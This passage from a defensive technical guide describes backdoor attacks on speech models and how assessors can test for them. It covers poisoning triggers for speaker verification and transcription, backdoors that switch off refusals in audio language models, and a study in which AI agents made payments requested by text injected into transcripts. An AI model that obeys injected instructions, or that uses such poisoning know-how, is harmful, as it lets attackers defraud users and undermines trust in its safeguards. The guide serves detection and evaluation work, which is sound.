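The average tends to fall as the number of targets grows, but some of the drop in the last row may be due to weaker poisoning, since each of the 50 targets had about 414 poisoned segments, compared with about 1,035 for each of the 20. The least effective of the 50 clicks still worked half the time, and clean accuracy was only about one percentage point below that of a clean model. Louder clicks worked better. In a single-target model trained on clicks of varying loudness, the attack success rate was 84.83% when the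 click was 3 decibels quieter than the speech and 93.32% when it was 3 decibels louder.

A backdoor can have a low attack success rate when several target speakers share a trigger. When Fortier's team used the same click for all 20 targets, the average attack success rate was 5.08%, but the model assigned another 94.71% of the triggered recordings to one of the other 19 targets. It had learned to associate the click with 20 of the 5,994 speakers. An assessor who checked one suspected target would see a rate of about 5% and might dismiss it, although a speaker picked at random would get less than 0.02%. It is safer to count how often the model identifies each speaker, with and without the trigger, and to look for any who become much more common with it.

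### Why one trigger rarely opens a verifier

Adding one trigger to recordings of every training speaker, so that it comes to resemble all of them, works against the training, which pushes different people's embeddings apart. Zhai and colleagues tried this by adapting the single-trigger method from *BadNets*. In three of four combinations of network and dataset, the verifier accepted the trigger in 0% to 2.5% of enrolments. In the fourth it accepted the trigger in 99.5%, but its equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, so it had become worse at telling people apart. *MASTERKEY* repeated the experiment with a single tone. The tone's embedding ended up next to one speaker's and had little effect on the others.

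An invented example shows what a trigger has to achieve. Suppose a system stores embeddings of only three numbers (real ones often have hundreds) and compares them by cosine similarity:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

An example verification system accepts a recording if the similarity between its embedding and the claimed person's stored embedding is above 0.70. Four people have enrolled, and no two of their stored embeddings have a similarity above 0.50. An impostor's ordinary speech has the embedding $(-1, 1, 1)$. Adding the trigger changes it to $(3, 4, 4)$.

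| Enrolled person | Stored embedding | Similarity without trigger | Similarity with trigger | Accepted with trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (4, 1, 1) | −0.27 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Ben | (1, 4, 1) | 0.54 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Carla | (1, 1, 4) | 0.54 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Dev | (1, −1, 0) | −0.82 | −0.11 | No |

For Ana, the calculation with the trigger is $(12 + 4 + 4)/(\sqrt{41}\,\sqrt{18}) = 0.74$. The trigger moves the impostor's speech to a point between Ana, Ben and Carla, close enough to each of them to pass. The attack success rate is three out of four, or 75%, compared with zero without the trigger. With a threshold of 0.80, the attack success rate would fall to 50%, and at 0.90 it would be zero. Because the rate changes with the threshold even when the model and trigger stay the same, an attack success rate for a verifier means little without its threshold.

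A better trigger could not have opened all four accounts. Let $v_1, \dots, v_K$ be the stored embeddings scaled to length one, $m$ their average, and $u$ the trigger's embedding, also scaled to length one. If $u$ has a similarity above $T$ with every $v_k$, its average similarity is above $T$ as well. That average equals $u \cdot m$, which cannot exceed the length of $m$. One sound can therefore pass for everybody only if

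$$T^2 < \|m\|^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_j \cdot v_k$$

The right-hand side is the average similarity over all pairs of enrolled people, including each person paired with themselves. For the four people it is 0.44, below the 0.49 needed for a threshold of 0.70. For Ana, Ben and Carla alone it is 0.67, so a single sound could open all three accounts at any threshold up to about 0.81.

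This suggests that the better a verifier separates people, the less effective a universal trigger can be. An assessor who can read the stored embeddings can calculate this limit for a real system. The embeddings have to come from the suspect model, because poisoning may have moved them closer together.

### Reaching people who enrol later

Zhai and colleagues used several triggers instead of one. They sorted the training speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices and gave each cluster its own quiet tone, with a poisoning rate of 15%. Someone who enrols later will probably resemble one of the clusters, and the system may then accept that cluster's tone as their voice. In the invented example, one tone might move speech towards Ana, Ben and Carla and another towards Dev. The team enrolled speakers who were not in the training data, played all 20 tones for each, and counted the attack as a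 success if the system accepted any of them. The poisoning raised the equal error rate by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. More clusters and louder tones raised attack success with almost no effect on the equal error rate, while a higher poisoning rate raised both.

A real system may lock after a few failed attempts. If only one tone works for each vulnerable person and the attacker can try only three at random, the team's highest attack success rate falls from 63.5% to about 10%. Clustering may also fail on stronger networks. Fortier and colleagues say it did not work on VoxCeleb2, though they give no figures. Their clean network had an equal error rate of 2.38%, compared with 11.3% and 12.0% for the clean networks Zhai's team tested on similar online video speech, so it probably kept different voices further apart.

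*MASTERKEY* returns to a single trigger but chooses its starting position. The attacker has no recording of the victim and no access to the victim's model. With a stand-in model, he computes the average embedding $c_j$ of each speaker in a public collection and looks for the point with the smallest average distance to all of them:

$$e_p = \arg\min_{e}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|e - c_j\|$$

The trigger is a synthetic voice near that point, speaking an ordinary sentence for about three seconds. The attacker mixes it into the recordings of every training speaker. The team expected this to work on new speakers because a large collection usually contains somebody with a similar voice. They found that the average similarity between a new speaker and the closest speaker in the public data rose from about 0.5 with 100 public speakers to more than 0.7 with 900.

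They fine-tuned six published networks on poisoned data to produce 53 models that differed in training objective, poisoning rate, share of poisoned speakers and trigger sentence. In each, they enrolled 310 people who had not appeared in the training data. The table gives the results at a poisoning rate of 15% for two training objectives. The first compares recordings with each speaker's average embedding, and the second sorts recordings by speaker.

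| Network | Trigger accepted, unpoisoned | Trigger accepted, poisoned (comparison training) | Trigger accepted, poisoned (sorting training) | Equal error rate: unpoisoned, comparison, sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.75%, 5.67%, 10.6% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 72.1% | 11.3%, 7.5%, 16.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 7.83%, 6.8%, 9.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.68% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 6.37%, 8.7%, 9.3% |
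| Vgg-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 100% | 9.37%, 8.46%, 11.2% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 70.7% | 5.56%, 9.63%, 12.4% |

The unpoisoned column shows that ECAPA accepted the trigger for 64.1% of people before poisoning, so poisoning added only 15.5 percentage points with one objective and 6.6 with the other. For the first four networks in the table, almost all of the effect comes from the backdoor. The difference may be partly because the team used the same cosine threshold, 0.75, for every network. At that threshold, a network that gives fairly high similarity scores even to different people would too easily accept a voice near the average. Accepting the trigger without poisoning is still a security problem, but retraining on clean data would not solve it, whereas a stricter threshold might.

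Comparison with an unpoisoned network also matters when the attacker poisons less data. D-Vector's attack success rate fell from 100% to zero once the poisoning rate dropped below 9%. ResNet-50 and AERT still accepted the trigger for roughly 40% of people at a poisoning rate of 1%, far above their unpoisoned rates. Vgg-M's attack success rate fell as low as 43% at lower poisoning rates, which isn't evidence of a backdoor because the unpoisoned network's rate was 52.2%.

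The number of speakers in the poisoned data also mattered. The team enrolled 921 people in another model and fine-tuned it on poisoned recordings of 100 to 500 other speakers. The trigger passed verification for 201 of the 921 people when the poisoned data had 100 speakers, 245 when it had 200, 862 when it had 300, and all 921 when it had 400 or more.

*MASTERKEY* also reports a stronger attack than the clustering attack, but its comparison is doubtful. The clustering results it lists for the TIMIT and LibriSpeech datasets exactly match those Zhai's team had published for TIMIT and VoxCeleb. Results on LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb are unlikely to be identical, so the LibriSpeech figures, at least, seem to be VoxCeleb results copied under the wrong heading.

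An attacker who controls training can directly move the embeddings of the enrolled people and the trigger closer together. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, trained a verifier to accept one attacker's voice as a match for any speaker. The attacker speaks or plays a recording of himself, with no added sound. With a fixed set of his recordings, the attack success rate was 92.0% on TIMIT and 87.4% on VoxCeleb. With any of his recordings, the rates were 91.0% and 74.8%. The equal error rate rose by no more than 2.4 percentage points in these tests.

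Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful if any one of the attacker's recordings passes, and they use ten. If a verifier wrongly accepts a share $a$ of impostor recordings, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ passes is

$$1 - (1 - a)^n$$

At the unpoisoned equal error rates of 4.3% and 12.0%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one false acceptance 36% and 72% of the time, even without a backdoor. Recordings of one person are not independent, so the rates are probably lower. Some weaker versions of the attack succeeded only 10% to 22% of the time, which also suggests lower rates. The paper reports unpoisoned success rates of 2.5% and 4.0%, but these are the same as the rates Zhai's team measured with tones. The appropriate control would be to play the attacker's own recordings to an unpoisoned verifier.

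Fortier and colleagues extended their click attack from identification to verification by looking for enrolled people who resembled the target, the training speaker whose label the attacker uses. They first reused their model with 20 targets and matched each with the most similar of 1,211 people who were not in the training data. These pairs had cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.73, and most attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then searched for the 20 most similar pairs across the two groups, with similarities of 0.75 to 0.98, and trained a new model with those targets. Several attacks now succeeded more than 90% of the time, all on pairs with a similarity above 0.80, but others failed despite a close match.

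For most enrolled people, the closest training speaker had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70. An attacker who knows the victim's voice can look for a close match before poisoning the data, but one who must choose targets blindly will probably reach few people. An assessor can also compare each enrolled person with all the training speakers and first test the people with the closest matches.

### A test procedure

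An identification test should use recordings from as many speakers as possible. The assessor runs each recording through the model with and without the candidate trigger, then calculates the attack success rate and the untriggered target rate with each speaker treated as the target. A speaker whose first rate is much higher than the second is probably a target, so the assessor doesn't need to guess whom the attacker chose. Each calculation has to leave out the speaker's own recordings. This matters most when there are few speakers, because a clean model for a household of four would otherwise appear to have an attack success rate of 25%.

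If the system can reject unknown voices, that option should stay on during the test. Kamel and colleagues explain that closed-set identification always names somebody from the known set, while open-set identification can also reject a voice as unknown. A trigger that pushes speech only slightly towards the target might work in a closed-set system but fail in an open-set one.

A verification test needs enrolled people who were not in the training data, and impostors who are in neither group. The assessor measures how often impostors pass as each enrolled person, with and without the trigger, at the threshold the system uses. Published results can't replace this measurement because they depend on the threshold the researchers chose. Zhai's team minimised the sum of false acceptances and false rejections, and Fortier's used the equal error rate threshold. A bank would probably choose a stricter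 threshold than either. If the owner may change the threshold later, the assessor should record the similarity scores so that anyone can work out the result at the new one.

The numbers of enrolment recordings and attempts should match normal use. According to Kamel's survey, speakers usually enrol with one to three samples, whereas Zhai and colleagues used five. An embedding stored from one recording will be less stable than an average of five, which could make an attack easier for some people and harder for others. If the system allows three attempts, testers should report the acceptance rate for one attempt and for three, and the untriggered control should use the same number of attempts.

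The size of the test limits what a negative result can show. If the verifier rejects a trigger for all $n$ people tested, the actual rate of acceptance could still be as high as about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because $(1 - 3/n)^n$ is about 5%. This upper limit would be about 1% for the 310 people in the *MASTERKEY* tests. For 20 people it would be about 14% rather than 15%, because the approximation is rougher for small groups. Enrolling the same 20 people five times each would not lower the limit to that for 100 people.

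An assessor can check the test on practice models trained with a known trigger, at several poisoning rates and with several networks, including the suspect model's own if possible. The suspect model itself has only one architecture and, if an attacker poisoned it, one poisoning rate. If the test misses the backdoor in practice models poisoned at 1%, a negative result on the suspect model is weak evidence against an attack at that rate. D-Vector and Vgg-M responded so differently to lower poisoning rates that one network is a poor guide to another.

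Practice models also need to cover more than one target speaker. Xiong and colleagues trained ECAPA-TDNN on LibriSpeech five times with GDBack, their all-pass filter trigger. They used a different target speaker each time and kept the other attack settings the same.

| Speaker number in LibriSpeech | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 95.57% | 98.82% |
| 40 | 99.70% | 98.89% |
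| 89 | 99.02% | 99.06% |
| 211 | 98.10% | 99.12% |
| 307 | 98.41% | 99.02% |

GDBack's attack succeeded on an average of 98.16% of recordings across the five target speakers, including 95.57% for speaker 26 and 99.70% for speaker 40, the highest of the five. The team's main result for this network and collection equals speaker 40's score, but the choice of target hardly changes the conclusion here. Training varies from run to run, so the speakers' voices may not explain even this difference. In the click attack, where every target also had its own click and its own group of poisoned speakers, results in one 50-target test ranged from 45.67% to 84.64%. Since GDBack's results changed so little with the target, the clicks and groups may account for much of that range. A test of a weak trigger therefore needs several targets and several versions of the trigger, and should report the lowest and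 highest results as well as the average.

### When the tester does not know the trigger

All these measurements depend on using a trigger close enough to the attacker's. GDBack, for example, hardly responds to a filter centred 500 Hz away from the right frequency. An assessor who tested only that filter would find normal clean accuracy and almost no attack success, and would probably clear the model. More test recordings would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help the assessor find the right trigger.

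Some backdoors can be triggered without the exact sentence used to poison the model. *MASTERKEY* poisoned models with one sentence, then tested them with three other sentences in the same voice. All three had median similarities of about 0.8 to the enrolled speakers. An assessor could therefore test a verifier without knowing the attacker's sentence, by using several synthetic voices close to the average of the training speakers. A verifier with no backdoor may also accept such a voice, so the assessor needs to compare the result with that of a clean network of the same type.

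Some backdoors are triggered by a person's natural voice, so adding sounds to recordings or changing their pitch will not reveal them. The verifier that Zhao's team poisoned had such a backdoor, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) uses the same kind of trigger in transcription. To test a verifier, the assessor can compare a large pool of ordinary speakers with all the enrolled people and look for anyone the system accepts under many names. This can find the attacker's voice only if the pool includes it. If the attacker trained the backdoor on a fixed set of recordings, even other recordings of the same voice may not activate it.

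Testers can also examine recordings as they arrive. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for triggered speech by distorting each recording and checking whether the model's answer changes, and reports that this also works for verification. The tester doesn't need to guess the trigger, but the method can flag an attack only when somebody submits triggered speech. The owner of a verifier can also search past accepted recordings for nearly identical embeddings under different accounts. An attacker who used one universal trigger on several customers would leave that pattern, even if each login looked normal by itself.

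## Testing transcription models and audio language models

An assessor needs a separate definition of success for each aim an attacker may have. In speaker identification, the assessor only has to check whether the model gives the attacker's chosen name. With a transcription model, the attacker may want to replace a sentence, reverse its meaning or add an instruction to it. An audio language model takes sound directly as input and replies to it, so the attacker may also want a reply that the model should refuse to give.

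### What counts as a successful attack

Word error rate can stay low even when an attack succeeds. Suppose someone says "the board did not approve the transfer".

| Attacker's aim (invented examples) | Transcript | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the sentence | system is offline | 100% |
| Add an instruction | the board did not approve the transfer pay the invoice today | 57% |
| Reverse the meaning | the board did approve the transfer | 14% |

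The reversed sentence has the lowest word error rate and could easily do the most harm.

A better measure starts with a rule $h$ that equals 1 if the attacker got the text he wanted and 0 if he did not. With $\mathcal{T}_e$ for the test recordings on which the attack could make a difference,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{x \in \mathcal{T}_e : h(f(T(x)), x) = 1\}}{\#\mathcal{T}_e}$$

The untriggered target rate uses $f(x)$ instead of $f(T(x))$. If the attacker wants to reverse meanings, $\mathcal{T}_e$ should exclude recordings whose meaning can't be reversed, such as "good morning".

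| Attacker's aim | The attack succeeds if | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the transcript with a fixed phrase | The whole transcript matches the phrase, ignoring capitals and punctuation | How often untriggered speech produces the phrase |
| Add a phrase or instruction | The transcript contains its essential words and the speaker did not say them | How often untriggered speech produces those words |
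| Reverse the meaning | The chosen change appears in the right place | How often an unpoisoned model makes the same change |
| Get a harmful reply | The model answers a request it should refuse | How often it answers such requests without the trigger |
| Make the system useless | Errors rise sharply | How much the same sound raises errors in an unpoisoned model |

A badly chosen rule can hide a working backdoor. If an attack adds "turn left" to whatever the speaker said, a rule that requires the whole transcript to be "turn left" will give an attack success rate of zero.

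### Environmental sounds that add a command

Early attacks on speech recognition mostly targeted models that choose from a short list of words. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) showed that an everyday sound could make Whisper write a whole command. They imagined a laboratory where a robot vehicle takes spoken instructions. Seven people each recorded the same 100 instructions, and the team fine-tuned the smallest version of Whisper on the recordings. The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and two versions of a forklift's reversing alarm. In the poisoned examples, the trigger came before or after the speech, and the transcript had an extra command such as "reboot" or "move forward and stop".

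When about 85 of the 1,700 training recordings (5%) were poisoned, the attack success rate averaged about 90% for triggers next to speech. The word error rate on clean speech changed by less than half a percentage point. Long commands worked about as well as short ones. Four of the five commands did not appear as complete phrases among the original instructions, so an assessor can't use the training transcripts to list the possible outputs.

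Most of the sounds also worked when nobody was speaking. The exception was the hydraulic lift, which barely reached 60% by itself at the highest poisoning rate. The team suspects that the model confused it with the industrial background noise in the training data. A test should therefore include each candidate sound alone, before speech, after speech and against background noise.

Bartolini and colleagues do not report an untriggered target rate, but it must have been low for ordinary speech. Their models had a word error rate of about 1%, and one unwanted two-word command would add 20 percentage points to the rate for a ten-word instruction. The error rate on speech does not show how often the models output the command for noise without speech, where even an unpoisoned model may invent words. As a control, an assessor needs to play the model noises that are similar to the trigger but unrelated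 to it.

Fixed phrases leave a trace in the training data because many different recordings share the same words in their transcripts. *GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing one word at a time. Its trigger is a burst of noise about 0.4 seconds long, laid over a spoken word at no more than about one-thirteenth of the word's amplitude. The model then replaces that word with the attacker's, for example writing "allowed" where the speaker said "denied". The attack success rate averaged 89.3% across four transcription models in English and Lithuanian. Each target word has its own noise, so an attacker can change several words in a sentence. An assessor is unlikely to guess the exact noise, but can compare the suspect model's transcripts with a trusted model's and look for single-word differences.

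### Triggers that switch off refusals

Audio language models usually learn to refuse harmful requests, but a backdoor can make them comply. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models with spoken requests about subjects such as fraud, hacking and physical harm. They altered 5% of the safety training data and counted an attack as successful if the model answered a request it should have refused. The table shows results on their own collection of requests.

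| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Average | Requests refused without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed speed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emotional tone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Background noise | 82.0% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 99.3% |
| Accent | 34.3% | 40.7% | 78.2% | 51.1% | 98.9% |
| Changed volume | 6.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 89.6% |

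Emotional tone still triggered the backdoor more than 90% of the time with only 3% of the data poisoned. Accent affected MiniCPM-o about twice as much as it did the other two models.

The last column matters when the team tests other collections of harmful requests. On AdvBench, the accent trigger had an average attack success rate of 53.0%, slightly higher than the 51.1% in the table. But without the trigger, the models refused only 54.7% of the AdvBench requests. If they answered the other 45.3%, the trigger added about 8 percentage points, compared with 50 on the team's own collection. Some of the non-refusals may have been irrelevant rather than harmful, which would make the real effect larger.

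Lin and colleagues conclude that these models are naturally resistant to changes in volume, but their trigger only made the whole recording louder or quieter. The amplitude modulation attack on speaker identification made the loudness rise and fall in a pattern and often succeeded, so a test should still include modulation.

To test refusals, an assessor can speak or play the same harmful requests at different speeds, in different tones and accents, and with different background sounds. An unpoisoned model might also refuse less often when speech is fast or noisy, perhaps because it misunderstands the request, so the assessor should run the same recordings through a trusted model of the same type and look for conditions in which only the suspect model refuses less often.

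### Which component carries the backdoor

Many audio language models have three components. An encoder turns sound into embeddings, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model generates the reply. Developers often download the components separately, so an assessor may have to test a system in which only one component comes from an untrusted source.

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, built such a system and trained it to transcribe speech and identify the speaker's emotion, among other tasks. They used a typewriter click as the trigger. The transcription attack counted as successful only if the model produced one fixed sentence exactly, while the emotion attack's target was the label "angry". One click was enough to change the emotion label, but the transcription attack needed clicks throughout the recording.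 The team's explanation is that a click affects only the nearby speech, whereas a false transcript has to override all of it. An assessor testing a transcription model with a short sound should therefore also try repeating the sound throughout the recording.

| Poisoned components | Attack success, transcription | Attack success, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Connector and language model | 91.0% | 91.0% |
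| Encoder and language model | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Encoder and connector | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0% | 57.1% |
| Reused encoder, others retrained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |
| Reused connector, others retrained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
| Reused language model, others retrained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

One clean component did not protect the system, and a poisoned encoder alone was almost enough for the attack to work. In these cases, the clean components came from a system already trained for the same tasks and were not trained further. The last three rows are closer to what happens when a developer downloads one poisoned component and trains the rest around it. In those rows, the fixed sentence never appeared, but the emotion backdoor survived in the encoder.

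The emotion figures need a check because the system often names the wrong emotion even without a trigger. With the reused encoder, clean accuracy was 67.4%. If the six emotions in the test were about equally common, the untriggered target rate could not exceed about 39%, so the 63.5% success rate is good evidence of a backdoor. For the reused connector and language model, the same calculation gives limits of 37% and 56%, so their success rates of 19.1% and 17.2% could come entirely from ordinary mistakes.

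Fortier and colleagues also compared embeddings of the same speech with and without clicks. In an unpoisoned system, the two were almost identical. In the encoder poisoned for transcription, their average cosine similarity fell to 0.62, but the outputs of the cleanly trained connector were almost identical. An assessor can use this comparison to examine an encoder before building anything with it. If a candidate trigger changes the encoder's embeddings much more than it changes a trusted encoder's, the encoder may be poisoned, even if the finished system transcribes normally.

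An encoder may contain other backdoors even if a test for one fixed sentence gives a result of zero. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, attacked encoders without knowing what developers would later use them for. When a sound such as a siren or a barking dog is present, the poisoned encoder produces embeddings that contain little information about the speech. The system then makes many more mistakes, although the attacker can't choose the false output. The attack worked on nine tasks, including transcription, after fine-tuning for each one. It succeeded where the fixed-sentence attack failed, probably because later components can learn to ignore an unwanted signal but cannot recover speech information that the encoder has discarded.

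An assessor who looks only for suspicious phrases will miss this kind of backdoor. The assessor should also measure how much each everyday sound raises the word error rate in the suspect model and in a trusted one. Yun and colleagues chose sounds that had little effect on systems with an unpoisoned encoder, so a large difference between the two models would be hard to explain without a backdoor.

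### One person's ordinary voice as the trigger

The attacks above require a change to the audio to activate the backdoor, but the one in *You Are the Trigger* does not. A team at Imperial College London altered speech models so that they transcribed most people normally but gave false output whenever one chosen person spoke. The attacker needs access to the model during fine-tuning and does nothing after that. The chosen person probably does not know that the backdoor exists.

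The team needed only two minutes of the person's real speech, which they supplemented with cloned speech, so anyone who has given a recorded interview is a possible target. In these tests, the attack success rate is the share of the target's recordings that produce the attacker's output, and the untriggered target rate is the share of other people's recordings that produce it.

#### A fixed phrase

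The simplest attack replaced everything the target said with "I am hacked". The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the team tested the attack on 190 of her recordings from sessions they had not used in training. They trained each model three times with different random choices. Figures after ± are standard deviations across the three runs.

| Model | Attack success rate | Untriggered target rate | Word error rate on LibriSpeech, before and after | Word error rate on FLEURS, before and after |
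|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% ± 14.3 | 1.7% ± 2.9 | 3.46%, 4.15% | 6.69%, 13.24% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% ± 1.3 | 0% | 2.4%, 3.05% | 9.2%, 10.29% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% ± 13.7 | 3.8% ± 1.3 | 3.54%, 3.88% | 5.87%, 30.92% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% ± 5.4 | 3.8% ± 1.3 | 5.75%, 1.87% | 9.90%, 26.32% |

Whisper and NVIDIA's Parakeet are transcription models, while the two Qwen models are audio language models. LibriSpeech is the less informative test because the team also used it in training. The damage was greater on FLEURS, which they did not use. Whisper-medium made about twice as many errors on FLEURS as before, although it never wrote the attacker's phrase. The Qwen models wrote the phrase for 26.12% and 19.46% of FLEURS recordings, none of which were of the target. An ordinary accuracy test would probably expose both Qwen models.

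Results varied widely between runs. No run can exceed 100%, so an average of 90.2% with a standard deviation of 14.3 means that one Whisper run reached only about 74% and the other two at least 96%. The untriggered target rate also varied. With 80 recordings of other people per run, 1.7% ± 2.9 fits four false activations in one run and none in the other two. An assessor who builds practice models to check a test should train each one several times.

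Dench was also an unusually easy target. The next table gives attack success rates for four other actors. The Whisper-medium figures are averages of three runs, and the study reports no spread for the other models.

| Target | Whisper-small | Whisper-medium | Whisper-large | Parakeet | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev Patel | 66.1% | 49.9% ± 25.1 | 96.0% | 80.8% | 8.5% |
| Michael Sheen | 15.9% | 67.7% ± 6.6 | 91.7% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
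| Naomi Watts | 6.0% | 53.2% ± 11.5 | 70.7% | 74.1% | 43.1% |
| Ryan Gosling | 15.5% | 61.5% ± 17.6 | 88.7% | 54.6% | 26.8% |

On Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, these four average about 21%, compared with 92.4% for Dench. Whisper-large was more vulnerable than the smaller versions for every target, so testing a small version could underestimate the risk to a larger one in use.

#### Similar voices

An assessor who has no recordings of the target may still be able to activate the backdoor with similar voices. The team tested this with groups of 16 people, using 20 recordings of each. On Whisper-medium, the people whose voices were closest to Naomi Watts's activated the backdoor tied to her voice in 10.9% of recordings, and 10 of the 16 did so at least once. The voices closest to Dench's activated her backdoor in 2.8% of recordings on Whisper-medium and 7.2% on Whisper-large. Almost nobody activated the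 backdoor tied to Sheen's voice.

Average rates can be misleading here too. On Whisper-large, 22 of the 320 recordings of people with Dench's accent (about 7%) produced the attacker's phrase. All 22 came from the same two people and made up more than half of their recordings. Measured similarity to the target's voice did not reliably predict who would be affected.

#### A reversed meaning

A second version of the attack added or removed "not" in Dench's sentences and left the other words alone. The team counted only recordings where this change was possible and checked only the place where it should appear. The poisoned Whisper-medium made the change in 35.0% ± 10.5 of Dench's recordings and 1.6% ± 1.4 of other people's. An unpoisoned model made it in 3.4% of Dench's, so the backdoor accounts for about 32 percentage points.

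This is much lower than the 90.2% for the fixed phrase, probably because the model has to work out a different change for each sentence. The attack also did more damage to ordinary transcription, raising the word error rate from 3.5% to 6.3% on LibriSpeech and from 6.7% to 19.7% on FLEURS. An owner who still has the original model could notice this decline, although fine-tuning for a special purpose can also make a model worse at other speech.

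#### An added payment instruction

The third version added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the end of whatever Dench said. Whisper-medium added it to 93.2% ± 5.0 of her recordings and 1.7% ± 1.9 of other people's. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the figures were 77.4% ± 11.0 and 3.3% ± 1.9.

The team then gave the altered transcripts to AI agents as the user's instructions. The agents could make payments in a simulated bank, and software checked whether the transfer went through. The percentages cover only transcripts that contained the added request, up to 32 from each run.

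| Agent | Transfers made, Whisper-medium transcripts | Transfers made, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% ± 40.7 | 94.8% ± 1.8 |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% ± 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% ± 7.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% ± 15.4 |

The paper's abstract has different figures, 96.9% for adding the request and up to 87.5% for making the transfer. The detailed results are a better guide because they include the number of recordings and the spread between runs.

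The risk to the target depends on both steps. Multiplying their rates suggests that Whisper-medium and Claude Opus together would make a transfer after about 77% of Dench's recordings. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and GPT-4o, the figure is about 73%, even though GPT-4o obeyed more often than any other agent. It is about 45% for Whisper-medium and Claude Haiku, but an attacker needs only one transfer to succeed.

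GPT-4o's results with Whisper transcripts varied so much that it must have followed the added request less than 20% of the time in one run and more than 80% in another. Small differences in the request's wording may have caused the variation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave.

### A test for transcripts and the agents that read them

The transcript contains the attacker's words but no sign of what triggered them. To find a voice trigger, an assessor has to record who is speaking and compare error rates by speaker, because the backdoor would probably not be noticeable in an average over everyone. Suppose a test has 200 speakers who say the same number of words, with a word error rate of 5%. If a backdoor replaces everything one of them says, that person's rate rises to about 100%, but the average rises to only about 5.5%. If it instead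 reverses the meaning of a third of that person's sentences by changing one word in each, and the sentences are 12 words long, the average rises by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Some people are harder to transcribe than others, so a high error rate for one person proves little. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, a news report on the study, recommends testing a fine-tuned model against the original version. For each speaker $s$, an assessor can calculate

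$$d_s = \text{word error rate}_{\text{suspect}}(s) - \text{word error rate}_{\text{original}}(s)$$

and look for anyone whose $d_s$ is far above the rest. If fine-tuning has made the model slightly worse for everyone, most values will rise together, and a targeted person should still stand out. The original must itself be trustworthy, since a backdoor present in both versions would cancel out.

Reversing the meaning of a sentence may change $d_s$ too little to stand out, so the assessor also needs to compare the two transcripts word by word. Added or missing negations deserve the most attention, along with changed names and amounts and any extra text at the beginning or end. If the original version isn't available, the assessor can use another transcription model for comparison, but the two models will disagree more often for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. When the Imperial team used Whisper-large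 transcripts as a reference for another model, the word error rate was about 11% even before the attack. Because a complete list of differences would be long, the assessor should start with those that change the meaning.

Ideally, everyone in the test reads the same script, which includes some sentences that contain negations and some that ask for an action. Any consistent difference in output between two people is then due to their voices or the way they speak. This also works for audio language models that produce no transcript, because the assessor can compare the models' replies and actions. The test should also include some unscripted speech, since people speak differently when they read aloud. The recordings should have full bandwidth, because this backdoor is weaker over a telephone line.

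The most important people to include are those an attacker would probably choose, such as executives who can approve payments. The system's owner usually knows who they are and can ask them for recordings. If some are unavailable, the assessor can use several people with similar voices, but Sheen's results show that this may fail to find a backdoor.

The number of recordings needed per person depends on how often the backdoor activates. If the recordings are independent, ten have a 99.9% chance of revealing a backdoor that activates half the time. They have only a 46% chance of revealing one that activates 6% of the time, as Naomi Watts's did on Whisper-small, and the assessor would need about 50 recordings to reach 95%. One strange phrase that nobody said is suspicious, but a single reversed negation could be an ordinary mistake, so the assessor should collect more recordings of the same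 person to see whether it happens again.

The agent needs a separate test without audio. The assessor can take ordinary transcripts, add an unrelated payment request to some of them and count how often the agent makes the payment from a simulated account. The same transcripts without the request are the control. GPT-4o's uneven results suggest testing several wordings and reporting each separately. This test is worth running even if the speech model passes every check, because it measures the damage a missed backdoor could do.

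An agent that obeys such a request may be working as its developers intended, since the request appears to come from the user. Training the agent to be more suspicious could also make it refuse real instructions. Help Net Security therefore recommends confirming payments through another channel. For example, the user could confirm the amount and recipient on their phone before any money moves. The assessor should check that the agent cannot complete a payment without this confirmation, and that the confirmation does not rely on speech processed by the same model.

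## Checking whether triggers survive loudspeakers, rooms and telephone lines

Most of the results so far come from recordings that researchers gave to the model as files. In many real systems, the sound first passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, or through a telephone line, and each of these changes it. Some triggers stop working as a result, while others still work in conditions where the model can barely recognise ordinary speech.

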